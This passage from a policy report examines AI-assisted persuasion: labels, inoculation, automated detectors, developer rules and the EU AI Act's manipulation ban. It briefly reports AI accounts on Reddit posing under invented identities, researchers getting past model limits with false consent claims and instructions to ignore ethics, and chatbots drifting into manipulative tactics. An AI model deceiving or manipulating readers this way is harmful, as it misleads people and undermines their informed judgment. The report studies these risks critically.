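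Attention is a much smaller obstacle when someone has to read the text. AI-assisted wording probably changed real decisions about the complaints to American financial firms described earlier, and the staff who handled those complaints were paid to read them. Councillors are in a similar position with letters from residents. People who ask a chatbot for advice are already giving it their attention.

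### Labels on AI text

A label saying that AI wrote a message could make readers more sceptical of it, either because they distrust AI or because they start to wonder what the message is for. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested this on 1,601 Americans in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026). Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, read an AI-written message supporting it, and rated it again. People rarely discuss the four policies used, which included letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers corrected factual errors in the messages by hand.

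The study randomly assigned participants to read that the message came from an "expert AI model", to read that it came from a human policy expert, or to read nothing about its author. The text was otherwise identical. Support rose by 9.74 points on average. The rise with the AI label was 1.04 points smaller than with the human label (95% interval from 2.89 smaller to 0.80 larger) and 0.11 points larger than with no label (from 1.73 smaller to 1.96 larger). Neither difference was statistically significant. The labels also did not significantly affect how accurate participants thought the message was or whether they would share it.

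Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain the result. Among participants who saw no label, 39% thought a person had written the message, 31% thought AI had, and the rest weren't sure. Older participants did respond less to messages labeled as AI-written than to those labeled as human-written.

The experiment rules out a large effect of labelling in this setting, but a label could still reduce persuasion by up to about a sixth without the researchers noticing. "Expert AI model" is a flattering description, and a plain "written by AI" might work differently. The data come from 2024, when attitudes to AI may have been different. In conversations, a label could even increase persuasion, because Tomaino found that people argue less with a partner they believe is an AI.

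A label also doesn't give readers the information they need to judge a choice of words. A councillor who learns that AI helped with the toll letter still doesn't know whether it swapped "toll" for "contribution". But a label would have been very useful on Reddit, because readers who knew that a model had written "I am a sexual assault survivor" would have known that the claim was false and could have ignored it while still weighing the arguments.

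The EU's AI Act requires labels on some AI text that informs the public about matters of public interest. It exempts text that a person has reviewed and that someone takes editorial responsibility for. That exemption is reasonable, but it covers much carefully worded persuasion. People running covert accounts also won't label anything voluntarily.

### Forewarning and inoculation

Warning people that someone will try to persuade them encourages them to counterargue. Inoculation also gives them practice at it. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the early 1960s, by analogy with vaccines. He had people read weak arguments against a view they had never heard anyone question, such as that brushing their teeth is good for them, together with rebuttals. They then resisted a stronger attack on the same view better than people who had read only arguments in favour of it.

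More recent versions teach people to recognise manipulation techniques, so the lesson applies to any topic. In 2022, Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported tests of short videos about such techniques, including emotionally loaded language. In a trial on YouTube with about 22,600 users, those who had seen a video as an advertisement were about five percentage points better at identifying the technique in a headline soon afterwards. Few studies in this area have shown an effect on people who were just browsing. But the trial didn't measure opinions, so it doesn't show whether people who recognise loaded language in a quiz also resist it.

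Training can also make people more suspicious without making them more discerning. In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments on inoculation games and found that players mostly became more likely to call any news item false, including true ones. The same effect would be a serious problem in training about persuasive wording, because a councillor who learned to distrust every sympathetic opening would also discount a resident who meant it.

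In the situations closest to this report's subject, general warnings didn't protect people from biased writing suggestions or lead them to correct distorted AI versions of their own opinions. People can spot loaded words once they know to look for them, but it is much harder to teach them to recognise an insincere concession, because it looks the same on the page as a sincere one.

### Detecting persuasion automatically

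Software might detect persuasion techniques that readers miss. Much of the work on detecting them uses a list of 23, including loaded language, name-calling, exaggeration and appeals to fear. Kao, Panasyuk and colleagues (2025, *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems*) had three models apply all 23 to 972 press releases from American government agencies, each in a long and a short form. This produced 134,136 hostile texts that researchers can use to study such attacks and prepare for them.

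Most of the techniques on the list openly pressure the reader. Hedging, courtesy and acknowledgement aren't on it, so a detector built around the list would probably flag an angry letter about the toll and pass a soothing one. Passing the soothing letter is right if it is honest, but the detector could also miss a dishonest one.

*Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* measures a similar gap. The researchers had four models rewrite persuasive human-written texts in several ways, then asked the same models whether each text was persuasive. The table shows how the models' F1 scores on the rewrites differed from their scores on the human originals. F1 combines the share of persuasive texts a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

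| How the models produced the text | Average change in F1 |
|---|---|
| Paraphrased the original | −0.67% |
| Made the persuasion stronger | +5.33% |
| Wrote freely from a one-sentence summary | +9.75% |
| Made the persuasion subtler | −20.42% |

The pattern was the same in the other five languages tested. Models asked to write persuasively without further guidance overdo it, so detectors catch careless misuse more reliably than careful misuse. The models tested were fairly small and dated from 2024 and 2025. Stronger models may be better detectors, but they may also write more subtly. Nobody tested the texts on readers, so some of the subtle rewrites may have lost the words that made the originals persuasive, in which case a detector that didn't flag them wasn't entirely wrong.

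If misuse is rare, even a good detector could flag more honest messages than manipulative ones. Suppose a council receives 1,000 letters, of which 50 are manipulative, and uses a detector that catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would flag 40 manipulative letters and 95 honest ones, so about 70% of the flagged letters would be honest. Because persuasion isn't in itself manipulation, the council would also first have to decide which persuasive letters are objectionable.

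Highlighting individual words, as the Russell Conjugation Illuminator does, is easier for software because the reader decides whether the words matter. Reddit's experience suggests monitoring account behavior to find covert accounts, although the company hasn't explained how it spotted the ones from Zurich.

### Limits set by developers

Developers can limit what a model does itself and what it helps users do to others. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, treats these separately. When Claude speaks for itself, it should change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. It shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Under the constitution's test, Claude has probably gone wrong if it wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them.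 A similar test is whether the wording would still work if the reader knew why the writer had chosen it.

These honesty rules don't stop Claude from writing a persuasive essay on request, because Claude and the user both understand that the essay isn't a statement of Claude's own views. Whether Claude should help a user persuade other people depends on the likely harm. Anthropic's usage policy, revised in September 2025, bars political uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target particular voters, but allows ordinary political writing.

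OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, says that the assistant must not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. In the 2025 versions, the examples of steering include selective emphasis and hiding relevant facts, so the rule covers framing as well as lies. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policies forbid using its services for manipulation, deception, political campaigning or lobbying. The lobbying rule is hard to enforce through the model because a resident and a paid lobbyist can type the same request.

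Google's rules for users prohibit fraud and deceptive impersonation. In September 2025, Google DeepMind also added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which lists the dangerous abilities it tests for. This addition covers only models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm. OpenAI, by contrast, had removed persuasion from the severe risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks in April 2025, relying instead on its usage rules and investigations of misuse.

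The companies have mostly tested how persuasive their models are. In 2024, Anthropic found that Claude 3's arguments were roughly as persuasive as people's. OpenAI had contractors rate replies written in the style of ChangeMyView, and GPT-4o's ranked at about the 78th percentile of human replies. Linch contrasts this with the Zurich experiment, where the accounts reached the 98th percentile of real users. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's contractors rated arguments, while the Zurich team counted deltas (which users award when a reply changes their view), picked the best of 16 drafts and let the models invent identities. Still, the contrast shows that rating a model's honest arguments reveals little about how persuasive it can be when people use it dishonestly.

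A persuasiveness score also doesn't measure whether the influence was legitimate. In Google DeepMind experiments that measured the two separately, how often a model used manipulative tactics didn't reliably predict whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing a model's influence with the results of deliberative polls, in which ordinary people receive balanced information, discuss an issue at length and then give their opinions. If people who talk to a model move in the same direction as people who deliberate, the model's influence is more likely to be benign. The researchers had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with models. The idea is promising for issues that have had such a poll, but a model could push people towards the deliberators' conclusion by unfair means and still score well.

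The limits built into a model depend on what users tell it. When the Zurich team had a model profile Reddit users, it falsely told the model that those users had given informed consent, 404 Media reported. Jaidka and Ahmed add that the team told at least some of its agents to disregard ethical implications. The 2024 models followed these instructions. Today's models may be harder to fool, but none can check a claim about consent from inside a conversation. A model could avoid this trick by refusing every request for tactful or persuasive writing, but then it couldn't help the resident.

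### What the EU's ban covers

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits selling or using an AI system that deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions are met. The techniques must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must lead someone to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

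The words "or effect" are important for AI because they prevent a company from defending itself merely by saying that it never meant to distort anyone's behaviour. This helps address systems that drift into manipulative tactics because those tactics score well. The Act also groups deception with manipulation, whereas Sunstein would prefer to keep them separate.

The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in the same month. They distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which may appeal to emotions but is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to judge for themselves. The harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that imitates a friend or relative to defraud someone. The table compares such a case with the loaded version of the toll letter; the verdicts are inferences from the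 text of the Act.

| Condition | "Contribution" in the toll letter | Chatbot that poses as a relative to get money |
|---|---|---|
| Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Doubtful | Yes |
| Appreciably impairs an informed decision | No, because the letter states who pays and how much | Yes |
| Leads to a decision the person wouldn't otherwise have made | Possibly, but almost impossible to prove | Yes |
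| Significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it | No | Yes, if the loss is large enough |

Most tactful or slanted wording fails at least two of these conditions. A softer tone leaves the facts available, and rewording usually has too small a persuasive effect for anyone to show that it changed a given person's decision. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from deployers' duties. Its preamble says that lawful, ordinary advertising isn't harmful manipulation.

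The Zurich replies would be a difficult case even if Switzerland were in the EU. The false identities were clearly deceptive, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that changing someone's mind about teachers' pay caused them significant harm. A case against a companion chatbot that makes lonely users feel guilty for leaving might be easier, if regulators could show that the extra hours of use damaged their health.

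Article 5's high threshold is deliberate. Lowering it would be risky because a law against slanted wording would give officials power over ordinary political speech. Other laws cover some of the gap. EU consumer law, for example, already prohibits misleading sales practices without requiring proof of significant harm, so a shop whose chatbot hides a compulsory fee can break that law even if the harm is far below Article 5's threshold.
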